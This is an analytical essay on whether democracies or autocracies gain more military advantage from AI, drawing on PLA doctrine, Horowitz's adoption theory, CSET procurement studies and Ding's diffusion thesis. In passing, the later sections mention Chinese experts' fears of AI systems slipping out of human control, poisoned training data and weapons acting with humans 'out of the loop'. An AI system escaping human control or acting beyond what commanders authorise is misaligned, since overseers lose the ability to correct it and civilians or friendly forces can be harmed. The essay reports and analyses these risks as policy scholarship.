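# Do democracies or autocracies gain more military advantage from artificial intelligence?

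## The question, its terms and the two opposing arguments

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort drone footage, plan operations, steer unmanned vehicles and help choose targets. International security analysts disagree about whether a country's political system helps or hinders it in turning these tools into military power. They mainly study China and the United States, and much of the combat evidence comes from the wars of Russia, Ukraine and Israel. The question dates back to at least 2016, when *Who'll want artificially intelligent weapons?*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, listed democracies, autocracies and the terrorist group ISIS as groups that might want them.

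The proposed cause is regime type, meaning whether a state's government is democratic or autocratic. In a democracy, voters can remove their leaders in contested elections, and courts, legislatures and a free press can check those leaders between elections. In an autocracy, one ruler or party holds power without such checks. China and the United States also differ in population, industry, alliances and recent experience of war, so a lead for either would not by itself show that regime type caused it.

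"Military advantage" can mean better technology, faster adoption or better results in war. Better technology means more capable models, chips, sensors or weapons than the rival has. Adoption means getting the technology to units that have changed their training and command to use it. Results include winning battles and deterring attacks. A country can have one of these advantages without the others. Takagi recalls in *New Tech, New Concepts* that many French tanks outperformed German ones in 1940, but the French army used them to support infantry and Germany defeated it quickly. Similarly, evidence that China publishes more AI papers would tell us about its technology, but wouldn't be enough to show that it would do better in a war.

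### China's party army and its three stages

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, answers to the Chinese Communist Party. Masaaki Yatsuzuka, writing in 2019 for NIDS, a research institute of Japan's defence ministry, calls it the Party's army, as Chinese leaders insist it is. On 30 July 2026 Xi Jinping, who heads both the Party and the commission that commands the PLA, spoke to a study session of the Politburo, one of the Party's top leadership bodies. Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026) reports that he called for stronger "absolute leadership" by the Party over the armed forces and named combat capability as the test of modernization. The Chinese version, Xinhua's *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十七次集体学习时强调* (2026), adds the old formula that the gun must always obey the Party. Xi wants the army to be both loyal and effective in combat,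 and much of the dispute is about whether AI makes it easier to achieve both.

In 2020 Xi summed up the PLA's path as mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. Each stage builds on the one before, according to *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a review of more than 100 articles from PLA-linked publications by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND. Mechanization gives the forces modern weapons, in numbers and quality to match other major militaries. Informatization links those weapons through information technology and turns what they sense into digital data. The forces then have more data than people can handle, and intelligentization brings in AI to manage it, automate weapons and speed up decisions. Wang and colleagues cite Fu Wanjuan, a professor at a PLA university, who wants the strategy to open "a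 new generational gap" between China's forces and those of developed countries.

Over nine years, the AI stage has grown from a brief mention in official texts into a standing goal. In his report to the Party Congress of October 2017, Xi set target dates of 2020 for basically completing mechanization, 2035 for basically completing military modernization, and mid-century for "world-class forces". He also asked the PLA to speed up the development of an "intelligent military". The defence white paper of July 2019 said, in the translation that NIDS uses, that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". In his report to the 2022 congress, which China Daily's *Party maps out path to progress* carries in English, Xi called on the PLA to pursue all three stages together, study the laws of intelligent warfare and build unmanned forces faster. In July 2026 he called for wider military use of "unmanned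 intelligent technologies" to "gradually establish an intelligent military system". The word "gradually" suggests that he thinks most of the work is still to come.

Intelligentized warfare is the PLA's term for war in which AI is central to weapons, intelligence and command. It has no official definition. Bassler and Noon (2021), in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, found that the PLA had adopted neither a definition nor a formal plan. Takagi, writing in about 2022, also found no government definition, and the July 2026 readouts contain the vocabulary but no explanation of it. Analysts instead use a working definition from Li Minghai of the PLA's National Defense University. In NIDS's English version, Li describes integrated warfare that relies on networked devices and uses intelligent weapons, and methods suited to them, on land, at sea, in the air, in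 space and in the "electromagnetic, cyber and intellectual domains".

Chinese and American usage differ on the last item on that list. Takagi translates it as the "cognitive" domain and argues that Chinese theorists see direct control of the enemy's will as the core of intelligentized warfare, whereas the Pentagon's 2021 report on China defined the term only as expanded use of AI and other advanced technology at every level of war. The strategist Pang Hongliang, for example, imagines tiny machines that slip into leaders' rooms to threaten them. Takagi notes that this is one author's scenario, not an official plan, and compares such hopes with the 1920s belief that bombing cities would make populations demand peace. The difference affects the wider question because an army that expects to win by frightening decision-makers will want different things from AI than one that expects to win by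 hitting targets faster.

### Adoption capacity

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018) applies to AI a general theory of why some militaries gain more than others from a new technology. The theory is about adoption capacity, his term for the money and organizational change a military needs to take up an innovation.

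1. Separate the technology from the military innovation. A tank is a technology. An innovation is a significant change in how a force organizes itself and fights, which lets it get more power out of what it owns.
2. Work out the financial cost. This depends on the price of each unit of hardware and on whether civilian firms also have reason to make the thing. Railways spread fast in the 19th century because merchants wanted them too, while stealth aircraft, which have only military uses, spread slowly.
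3. Work out the organizational cost. It is high when the innovation upsets what a force sees as its main task, or threatens the standing of the people at the top, such as fighter pilots in an air force.
4. Infer who gains. If few can afford to copy the innovation, the first adopter keeps its lead. If rivals can copy it cheaply, the lead shrinks. If it demands great organizational change, rich and established powers may fail to adopt it at all, and this is how the balance of power can shift.

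Horowitz's main example is the aircraft carrier, which the British navy invented in 1918. British admirals were the world's best at fighting with battleships, so they saw the new ship mainly as a way to carry spotter planes for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies, which were less committed to the battleship, changed naval warfare by using the carrier as a floating airfield that could strike on its own. Carrier warfare was hard to copy even after its value was clear. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master it and failed, and Horowitz judged in 2018 that China's navy, after two decades of work, was only starting to become competent at it.

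These cases do not divide well by regime type. Britain and the United States were both democracies but fell into different groups, while Japan, where the military dominated government by the 1930s, fell into the same group as the United States. The theory's variables do not include elections or ruling parties. Anyone who accepts the theory and still thinks regime type matters has to show how, for instance that autocracies find the money more easily, or that democracies can more easily make changes their admirals oppose.

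The theory is harder to apply to AI because Horowitz regards AI as an enabler, closer to electricity than to a missile, so the money and organizational change needed to adopt it vary by use. Project Maven, an early Pentagon AI programme, was meant to tag objects in drone video, which threatens nobody's career. Swarms of cheap drones, or algorithms that coordinate a whole battle, would require new specialist jobs and promotion paths, and might make expensive crewed aircraft look wasteful. Finished software is also easy to copy, though training it can require a lot of expensive computing. Horowitz therefore left open whether military AI will stay close to commercial AI and spread quickly to many countries, or whether the most important uses will have no civilian counterpart, which would keep whoever builds them first ahead for longer. He was writing about narrow AI, built for one task, and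 thought that no use of AI yet counted as a military innovation. The general-purpose models of 2026 go beyond the cases he considered, but his questions about cost and organization still apply.

Horowitz argued that nearly every kind of government has reasons to want military AI. Democracies can use it to put fewer soldiers at risk and lighten the burden of war on the public. Autocracies "do not trust their people in the first place", and handing some military decisions to algorithms lets them rely on people less. These are reasons for wanting military AI, and a government that wants it may still adopt it poorly.

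Chinese military writers now worry about the same gap between having technology and using it well. PLA Daily's *军规先于算法* ("Military rules before algorithms", 2026) warns that a technical advantage does not automatically become combat capability, and that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons never changed war through technology alone. In *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先*, a commentary for the same newspaper, Zhang (2026) complains that some units have received new equipment while their commanders still plan by old habits. Without connected data and trained people, he writes, even advanced devices are scattered "technological ornaments". Such commentaries are meant to spur officers on, so they are good evidence that the PLA recognizes the problem but weak evidence of how widespread it is.

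### Three pairs of premises

The case for autocracies and the case for democracies each rest on three premises, and the premises answer one another:

1. On supply, an autocracy can command data and firms for its military. A democracy innovates openly, and so produces better technology.
2. On delegation, an autocrat can replace people he distrusts with machines. A democracy can trust its junior commanders, and so gets more out of both people and machines.
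3. On limits, an autocracy faces fewer legal and ethical restraints and can field AI sooner. A democracy exposes its systems to scrutiny, and so ends up with more reliable ones.

Few Western authors defend the full case for an autocratic advantage, which appears mostly as a warning or as a position to refute. The US National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up under former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned in its final report of March 2021 that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era, and that China had the power, talent and ambition to overtake it within a decade. In their 2022 book *The New Fire*, Ben Buchanan and Andrew Imbrie, Georgetown University researchers who both later took government posts, call it too fatalistic to think that AI must favour autocracies. They argue that democracies can use AI in their armed forces in ways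 that keep their values and put autocracies on the defensive.

China's main instrument for supplying its military with AI is military-civil fusion, the policy of sharing technology between the military and civilian firms and universities. NIDS cites the state's 2017 AI plan, which called for AI technology to flow both ways and for its use in command, simulation and equipment. One sign of whether the policy works is how much the PLA buys from nontraditional vendors, which are suppliers that report no state ownership and are outside the established defence industry.

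Kathleen Hicks, US deputy defense secretary from 2021 to 2025, argued the opposite in her speeches. In August 2023 she announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to counter China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops, and she said China could not match the ingenuity of a free and open society. Hicks was speaking for the department that had to deliver the plan, and her speeches do little to test the democratic premise. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on Pentagon policy for autonomous weapons, is more guarded. His 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* identifies data, computing hardware, talent and institutions as the factors that will decide the contest. He doubts that China's population gives it a decisive lead in data, since the big American platforms draw users worldwide, and he puts great weight on institutions, the organizations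 that turn the other three into something useful.

Horowitz has evidence for each side. Soviet central planning was good at perfecting existing technology but poor at invention, which supports the case for open systems. Yet he thinks defence may be an exception to the rule that markets do best, because only a government can say which military uses it needs and pay for the early research. His work on how technology spreads also raises a problem for Hicks's argument. If open research produces the best AI, rivals can read the research and copy the code, so the inventor's lead may be short. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding likewise considers diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy or a military after its invention, more important than invention.

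In this debate, **delegation** can mean passing a decision down to a junior commander or handing it over to a machine. Western armies prize delegation to people, which they call mission command. Superiors set the aim, and subordinates choose how to reach it. Delegation to machines is usually described in terms of a loop. A machine with a human in the loop needs a person's approval before it acts. With a human on the loop, a person can only interrupt it, and with a human out of the loop, people have no part in the action.

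The autocratic premise starts from Horowitz's remark about distrust, which Elsa Kania's studies of the PLA examine in detail. Some recent Chinese writing goes further than the premise requires. Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng, in *把握作战体系智能化演进特征* (2026), a China Military Online essay on the intelligentization of combat systems, argue that command through a central node is too slow for AI-driven war. They want commanders to set rules of engagement and limits of authority in advance, then let large numbers of "micro-decision centres" act within them. They expect humans to move from in the loop to on it, and perhaps eventually out of it. Mayer, in *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (2025), instead reads the PLA's 2020 strategy textbook as a plan to use AI to speed up decisions at the centre. The two positions are closer than they look, because whoever writes the rules keeps a good deal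 of control, and a leader who distrusts his officers may find a rule-bound machine easier to accept than a captain with discretion. The democratic premise is most likely to be right about what happens when events outrun the rules, because such a force might not cope.

One argument for an autocratic advantage is that accepting fewer limits on military AI saves time. Mayer suggests that China's willingness to do without some of the legal and ethical restrictions of democracies could let it field swarms and AI-driven command systems earlier, though he says this does not guarantee superiority. The American commissioners shared part of this concern and opposed a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons, partly because they doubted that Russia or China would comply. Some leaders of AI companies, which supply the technology, have since joined the debate.

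Supporters of the democratic case reply that limits on military AI help democracies at least as much as they hinder them. The commissioners gave a chapter of their report to "justified confidence", reasoning that commanders will not adopt, and troops will not use, systems that behave unpredictably. Hicks also described the Pentagon's rules for responsible AI as part of what would keep the United States ahead. Scharre, however, fears that competition will push militaries on all sides to field systems before testing them properly, and a democracy that did so could lose the reliability on which this argument depends.

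At least some Chinese officers care about reliability. Wang and colleagues found that PLA publications from January 2024 to July 2025 paid little attention to uncontrolled AI or the risk of escalation, but in November 2026 Sheng, Liang and Song listed opaque algorithms, poisoned data and loss of control among the main dangers. They called for stability tests before any system enters service and mandatory human review at set points in the decision chain. An army can want these safeguards for purely military reasons, even if no court or newspaper demands them. Showing that reliable weapons are better is therefore not enough to support the democratic premise, which also needs evidence that outside scrutiny finds faults that a military left to itself would miss or hide.

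## Data, state direction and the supply of technology

Autocracies may have an advantage in the supply of AI technology for two reasons. They can collect data and share it with developers without asking anyone's permission, and they can direct firms and universities to work for the military.

### The data advantage

The best-known argument that China's data gives it an advantage in AI comes from *AI Superpowers*, a 2018 book by Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who once ran Google's business in China. He thought that researchers had already published the main breakthroughs in AI and that the remaining work was to apply them. For that work, a competent engineer with a lot of data would beat a brilliant one with less. China had more internet users than any other country, and they paid for meals, taxis and shared bicycles by phone, so Chinese companies had records of what people did offline as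 well as online.

Lee wrote about business, but defence analysts took up the idea. In *The United States Can Only Achieve AI Dominance with Its Allies*, Ryseff (2020) described a worry among American experts that elite researchers and fast computers would no longer be enough to stay ahead of China in military AI. He wrote that Chinese experts expected their country's larger population and lax privacy controls to give it a lasting lead in collecting data.

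The main reply is *Messier than Oil*, a 2020 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET argues that comparing countries' total data is of little use, because an AI system needs examples of the particular task it has to do. For any one application, the leader is the country whose developers first store, clean and label the relevant data and prepare it for training. *The Geopolitics of Data*, a summary of the paper by the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the example of a self-driving tank. Traffic data from civilian cars wouldn't help it cross shell-pocked ground. China's government, unlike the US government, can requisition commercial data, but that power doesn't help much if the data is the wrong kind. CSET also thought that newer methods might make huge collections of real-world data less important, though it was unsure how well they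 would suit military needs.

The PLA's requests to suppliers support CSET's point. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines requests from 2023 and 2024. Some were for projects to map underwater noise, salinity and the temperature layers that affect sonar. The PLA wants this data partly to find American submarines, and payment apps can't supply it. Surveillance data is much more useful for some other requests, such as those for facial recognition at military bases. One buyer wanted the capacity to store at least five million faces.

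The US military has trouble using the data it owns. The Defense Innovation Board (2024), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, found that parts of the department were innovating in "vertical silos" and that access was still the central obstacle to sharing data. Hicks's department-wide "data decrees" of 2021 had proved hard to put into practice. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, rejected the comparison of data to oil and said he treated data as mineral ore (quoted in War on the Rocks). The ore comparison fits both countries better because data, like ore, is worth little until someone refines it.

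There is good evidence that state data can help AI firms, at least in one industry. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) studies Chinese firms that make facial-recognition software. A firm hired by the police can train its algorithms on street-camera video, then reuse the data or the algorithms in products for shops. But police work also takes up engineers who could have been making commercial products, so the net effect could be positive or negative.

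The economists identified 7,837 firms and linked them to a database of about three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and to official records of new software. They called a public security contract "data-rich" if it came from a prefecture with more surveillance cameras per person than the median, and "data-scarce" if it came from one with fewer. Of the firms they compared, 387 had a data-rich first contract and 532 a data-scarce one. In simplified notation, they estimated:

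software(i, t) = A(T) × rich(i) + B(T) + firm(i) + period(t) + error(i, t)

Software(i, t) is the total number of commercial programs that firm i has released by half-year t, and T is the number of half-years before or since the firm's first contract. Rich(i) is 1 if that contract was data-rich and 0 otherwise. The firm and period terms remove fixed differences between firms and industry-wide changes. B(T) tracks the output of firms with data-scarce contracts, so A(T) is the extra output that goes with richer data.

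Firms with data-rich contracts released about 1.0 more commercial program than firms with data-scarce contracts after one year and 1.9 more after three, a rise of 20.2% on the level before the contract. Output of government software also rose, by 2.9 programs. The two groups did not differ significantly before their contracts, which makes it less likely that police in camera-heavy areas had picked faster-growing firms. The result also held when the economists counted only major releases and when they allowed for each firm's age, funding and earlier output. But firms with data-scarce contracts also released about 5.8 more commercial programs over the three years, so the extra data was associated with only about a quarter of the growth that followed a data-rich contract.

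Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes' AI Innovation Advantage* presented the findings as a sign that authoritarian rule may itself give a country's firms a decisive lead in facial recognition. The study compares Chinese firms only with one another, so it cannot show this. A democracy that let contractors train software on its police video might get the same effect. The main results also measure the number of programs, not their accuracy, and the customers were mostly police forces and businesses. The results support the autocratic premise for military tasks that resemble street surveillance, but provide little evidence about other military tasks.

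Political scientists Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts argue that autocracies make some of their own data less accurate. People who fear punishment hide what they think, and censors delete much of what they do say, so a model trained on the remaining text misrepresents public opinion. In a 2021 experiment, Yang and Roberts trained language software on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, and on the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. The Baidu version associated "democracy" more closely with negative words than the Wikipedia version did, and this bias carried over into a program that rated news headlines as positive or negative.

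Probasco and colleagues found PLA requests for systems that would predict social unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data. Censorship would weaken forecasts about China most, since developers can still collect uncensored text from Taiwan or the United States. It does not affect sonar recordings or satellite images.

### State direction and the PLA's suppliers

Chinese leaders have tried to join civilian and military industry since 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi made it a central policy. The phrase has since become rarer in public. *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2026), an article from The Diplomat reposted by QOSHE, argues that Beijing dropped the name because it irritated Washington but kept the strategy. *Back to the Future* (Cheung, 2025)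 describes a newer policy, National Strategic Integration, which aims to tie the civilian and military systems together across many fields. Cheung calls it opaque and still at an early stage.

Jonathon Lee (2025) concludes in *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy* that military-civil fusion has sped up the PLA's modernization. Kania (2023) told a US congressional commission, in *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, that fusion was unlikely to achieve the seamless integration the Party wants but was still a critical enabler.

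*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), another CSET study, examines 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The notices covered drones, language and vision models, simulators, data systems and much else, and named 1,560 winning organizations. After crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organizations, the researchers found that only 338 organizations had won two or more contracts, and sorted these into three groups.

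| Repeat winners | Number | Total known value | Average known value | Share of visible bids won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 | 63% |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 | 61% |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 | 61% |

State firms and research institutes with defence links filled 11 of the top 15 places. The China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state conglomerate that makes radars and command systems, led the state firms with 90 contracts. Only one nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won 20 or more. Yet nontraditional vendors together won 764 contracts, more than either of the other two groups. They made up 72% of the repeat winners but received only about 26% of the known contract value, because most of their contracts were small.

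Through these vendors, the PLA is buying AI from outside its old circle of suppliers. Two-thirds of them were founded after 2010, and nearly all the repeat winners with under $10 million in registered capital belong to this group. A few have sold the PLA more than components. Sichuan Tengden, founded in 2016 by a former fighter-aircraft designer, supplied the TB-001, a combat drone that the PLA Rocket Force has flown around Japan and Taiwan. This sale is one of the first known cases of a non-state firm selling the PLA a complete weapons system.

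The label depends on what firms report about their own ownership, however, and McFaul and colleagues think many almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state. Tengden, for example, took large investments from two regional governments. The bid figures suggest that private firms compete on fairly even terms, but each notice lists only the three most competitive bids, so the figures leave out weaker losing bids. State firms also remain sheltered from competition for major weapons.

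The records also don't show that fusion brought these firms in. Many grew up during a boom in China's civilian technology industry, which might have produced willing suppliers without any special policy, and the researchers say the cause is unclear. The PLA found these suppliers by publishing tenders and choosing among bidders, much as a democracy's defence ministry would. The contracts are therefore weak evidence for an autocratic advantage based on a ruler's power to order firms to deliver. But they do show that an autocracy can run a competitive market for military AI, which weakens the claim that such markets are a democratic strength.

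### From requests to working systems

CSET's study of requests covers an earlier stage, when PLA buyers publish what they want and invite offers. Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years, focusing on command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting. One buyer wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another wanted a library of faked video, audio and images built from material in at least ten languages. Many of the requests were for technology to counter American strengths, especially submarines and satellites.

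Many of these projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. The researchers take this as a sign that the PLA is testing prototypes widely and expects some to fail. Rapid trial and error is supposed to be an advantage of open societies, but the PLA seems to be attempting it too. Its buyers are also cautious, however. Many requests accepted only firms with at least three years in business, which excludes new companies that might have the best ideas. In January 2026, Liao and Arostegui were still asking, in *Can the 15th Five-Year Plan Fix the People’s Liberation Army’s Procurement Bottlenecks?*, whether Beijing's new plan could clear the PLA's procurement blockages.

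The requests also show that the PLA depends on foreign hardware. Some were for advanced chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD, and others were for large language models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, which had trained its models on American hardware. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Probasco and colleagues argue that relaxing the controls would help the PLA. The requests don't show that the chips arrived, but they suggest that some buyers preferred American chips to Chinese alternatives.

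Limited access to chips constrains China, but it is poor evidence about how regime type affects military AI. American firms design the leading chips and a Taiwanese company makes most of them, so the US government can restrict sales to a rival. It has approved sales to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which are also autocracies. China's difficulty comes from its relations with the United States and its place in the supply chain. Export controls are also a form of state direction, in which a democracy tells its own companies whom they may sell to.

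Requests show what buyers wanted and awards show that suppliers agreed to provide it, but neither set of documents shows what Chinese units can do with AI. The supplier still has to deliver something that works, engineers have to connect it to sensors and networks, and troops have to learn to use it while an enemy jams their communications. Probasco and colleagues had no information on how well the systems performed and could not tell how many the PLA had adopted.

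Public records also leave out classified work, which may include the most important projects. The awards with published prices totaled $535.5 million over two years, a tiny share of a military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year. The award notices are good evidence that the PLA is serious about acquiring AI, but a poor basis for estimating how much it has.

### Ding's diffusion thesis

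Jeffrey Ding's 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* explains why the later steps may decide the contest. It studies general-purpose technologies, which keep improving and come to be used across the whole economy. Ding argues that the largest gains come decades after the invention and go to the country that spreads the technology most widely, whereas the usual view is that the country that invents it or dominates the new industry around it pulls ahead. Spreading it requires many ordinary engineers who can adapt it to factories, farms and offices, as well as a few brilliant inventors.

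His historical cases support this. Germany led in much of the new chemistry of the late 19th century, but the United States spread machine-based manufacturing through more of its economy and became the leading industrial power. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and important kinds of computer chip, and many Americans expected it to overtake their country. But the United States trained more software and computer engineers, used computers in more industries, and stayed ahead.

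Ding thinks people who count papers, patents and research spending overrate China for the same reason. In a 2023 article he divided the indicators in the Global Innovation Index, a yearly ranking of countries, into those that measure invention and those that measure the spread of technology. China's average rank was about 14th on invention and about 47th on spread. These figures describe China's whole economy and predate the boom in language models, so they are only a rough guide to the PLA in 2026.

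Ding and Allan Dafoe applied the argument to armed forces, comparing AI mainly to electricity. Electricity changed war gradually, through communications, factories and many kinds of equipment, and militaries gained more from it when they could draw on a civilian economy that already used it widely. If AI is similar, military gains will depend on how easily people, skills and products move between civilian industry and the armed forces. Military-civil fusion is a policy meant to ease that movement, and the 243 nontraditional vendors are a sign that some of it is happening.

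Ding's thesis does not automatically support the case for either democracies or autocracies. Like Horowitz's work, it weakens the claim that open societies win because they invent more, and it also weakens the claim that an autocracy wins by concentrating money on a few national champions. The United States has the stronger record in Ding's historical cases, but the Pentagon's data silos show that a country can spread a technology widely through its economy and still struggle to use it in its military.

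### Who experts thought was ahead, 2017 to 2026

In November 2017 Eric Schmidt told a Washington conference that China would catch up with the United States in AI by 2020, surpass it by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. He was reacting to the AI plan that Beijing had published that July. Ding was more doubtful a few months later. Shephard Media's *Deciphering China's AI militarisation* reports that his Oxford study found that China faced as many hurdles as the United States in turning AI into a military advantage, and that he considered much of the Chinese writing on the subject abstract and speculative.

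No settled view emerged over the next few years. In its 2020 data paper, CSET concluded that no country had a clear advantage in military AI. Schmidt's commission warned in 2021 that China could still overtake the United States within a decade, and in April 2023 Kania described the American advantage in emerging technologies as "neither assured nor unassailable".

By then large language models had changed what analysts were comparing. These models were trained largely on text from the open internet, where China's population gave it no special advantage, and training them took enormous numbers of advanced chips, which Washington had begun to restrict. American firms took the lead. Schmidt's forecast for 2025 proved wrong for the most capable systems, and as of December 2026 the strongest general-purpose models are still American. The best Chinese models are some months behind, but they are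 the best available for anyone to download. A lead of months in published models could matter little to a military that takes years to adopt them.

Experts have therefore shifted their attention from who has the best model to who can use one. In February 2026 Probasco and colleagues wrote that China trailed in frontier models, but that this did not mean the US military would do better at deploying AI. Goldman and Grossman (2026), a strategist at the US National Security Agency and a data scientist at the University of Chicago, argue that militaries should compete for "analytic superiority", the ability to collect and process data, build models from it and put those models into military systems. Data matters again on this view, but an organization must work on it continually, whereas Lee compared it to an oil field. The American lead in models is well documented, but judgments about who leads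 in military use rest on much weaker evidence, because nobody outside the PLA has published a reliable count of the Chinese units that use these systems.

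## Party control and trust in commanders and machines

Once the PLA has bought an AI system, its leaders have to decide how much freedom to give the system and the officers who use it. A ruler who distrusts his officers might automate more, because a machine doesn't disobey or plot against him, or he might automate less, because if he won't let a colonel make decisions, he may not let software make them either. So knowing that an autocrat distrusts his army isn't enough to predict how he will use AI.

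### Two predictions from the same distrust

Robert Work, then the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian, made the best-known argument that autocracies will automate more in a speech at a Washington think tank, *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015). His "hypothesis" was that authoritarian regimes see people as the weak link and will "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions". His main evidence was that the Soviet Union had intended to fully automate its network of sensors and precision weapons. He also quoted Russia's chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, who expected robot units that could fight independently. Both examples are plans, and neither shows an autocracy fielding such a force. In remarks reported by the Daily Herald, Work added a political motive, saying that autonomous weapons would keep the power to act among a handful of leaders.

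Work believed that only people should decide to use lethal force, but he wanted machines to take over when an attack comes too fast for people to respond. His example was Iron Dome, the Israeli missile defence system, which holds fire if it calculates that an incoming missile will land on open ground. Israel is a democracy, and its use of Iron Dome shows that a military can automate for speed without distrusting its soldiers.

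Work expected young Americans to outperform people who had grown up with the same technology under an authoritarian regime. As an example of their initiative, he described Cold War submariners who built a device to pick out the peanut-butter sweets from a mixed bag by measuring electrical resistance. When asked whether this advantage would last, he wouldn't promise it would. If rivals became better at empowering junior leaders and letting them fail, he said, "that's going to be a problem". His argument therefore depends on how an army treats its junior leaders, which an autocracy could change.

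Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, found support for both predictions in Chinese military writing. She judged that the PLA might be more willing than the US military to take humans out of the loop. Some Chinese thinkers expected a battlefield "singularity", a point at which people could no longer keep up with the speed of combat, and she had seen little discussion of legal or ethical limits. PLA commanders also practised "skip-echelon command", bypassing the headquarters below them to direct small units or even single weapons, which information technology had made easier. Kania thought AI might appeal to such commanders as a way to work around subordinates they distrusted.

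Kania also gave reasons to expect the opposite. Leaders who are reluctant to give authority to subordinates might be just as reluctant to give it to a machine and lose control. The Party could also see some AI as a threat to its authority. In 2017 the Chinese company Tencent shut down two chatbots after they criticized the Party as corrupt and incompetent. Kania thought the PLA was unlikely to move to full autonomy soon, and she doubted that its officers agreed on the question.

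The two predictions are easier to reconcile if we separate delegation to people from delegation to machines. An officer with discretion may refuse an order or back a rival. Software has no ambitions, but one fault can affect every vehicle that runs it, and the ruler has to trust the engineers who wrote it. A general who uses AI to sort reports and draft plans, but makes the choice himself, has delegated little to officers or machines. He may delegate less than before, because he can now follow units that he used to leave to a colonel. A distrustful ruler might therefore buy a lot of AI for his headquarters but resist AI that acts where he can't call it back.

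How much a leader delegates also depends on the weapon, in democracies as well as autocracies. Work recalled that in the 1950s the United States planned to let battalion commanders decide when to fire the Davy Crockett, a small nuclear missile. He called this "a scary thought". The PLA keeps its missile forces under the direct control of the Central Military Commission, through which Xi commands the armed forces.

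### Kania's later view of PLA command

By 2019, Kania's emphasis had shifted to whether the PLA could find enough talent, collect the right data and adapt its organization. Horowitz asks similar questions about any military. Kania's more recent work disputes the common view that an army under Party control must have rigid command.

The PLA's criticism of its own officers supports that view less than it first seems to, because it concerns competence rather than loyalty. Since about 2015, Chinese military leaders, including Xi, have complained that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. They call these failings the "five incapables". A leader who trusted every officer politically would still have reason to give such commanders software that helps them decide.

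According to Kania (2025), in *Command Confrontation*, the PLA responded by adding specialized opposing forces to make exercises more realistic, reforming the courses at its National Defense University, and trying to teach junior commanders to use their initiative. Strategy and the coordination of joint operations remain centralized, but the regional headquarters seem to be training to combine this central control with more freedom at lower levels. Kania thinks these changes are large enough to challenge the claim that the PLA can't adapt, although Chinese military writers still admit that the PLA has not fully resolved the five incapables.

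She also calls the PLA's approach to human control pragmatic. Its thinkers have mostly looked for the mix of people and machines that works best in combat, and been less inclined than their Western counterparts to treat traditional human control as an absolute requirement. Many still expect people to matter. Liu Guozhi, a general who led the commission's science and technology work, predicted that the "highest form" of intelligence in future would combine human and machine intelligence.

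Kania's Harvard dissertation, *China's Command Revolution*, makes a similar argument from the PLA's longer history. She argues that the PLA can, within limits, combine central control with initiative and decentralized fighting. Its leaders weigh the risks and benefits and adjust the balance for different kinds and levels of warfare. She thinks the changes came mainly from ideas about future technology, which military and scientific experts developed in response to guidance from the top.

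This is good evidence that Party control allows reform, but it doesn't show how the reforms would work in a war. Kania relies mostly on military textbooks, journals, official media and accounts of exercises, and China has not fought a war in more than four decades. An officer may show initiative in an exercise that rewards it and then wait for orders in a war, when a mistake could end his career. Her 2025 paper also came out before the investigations of January 2026 reached the PLA's most experienced commanders.

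### Chinese experts' doubts about the machines

Replacing officers with AI makes sense only if the ruler trusts the AI more than the officers. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), a CSET study, shows that many Chinese specialists have doubts about AI. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. Authors from the PLA or its universities wrote 20 of these, and defence industry researchers wrote another 16.

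Some authors complained that they couldn't explain or predict what AI systems would do. Others feared that people would lose control of the systems, or that enemies would corrupt the training data. Several thought AI was suited only to narrow tasks and couldn't reliably tell combatants from civilians. They worried that poor systems would hit friendly forces, escalate a crisis or fail in battle. Most believed the United States was ahead in military AI.

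Experts also worried about the PLA's data. Those at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the military still recorded some data on paper and rarely digitized it. Others pointed out that China has no recent combat data and that its exercises lack the scale and intensity of real war. The PLA also lacked standards for testing, and nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet.

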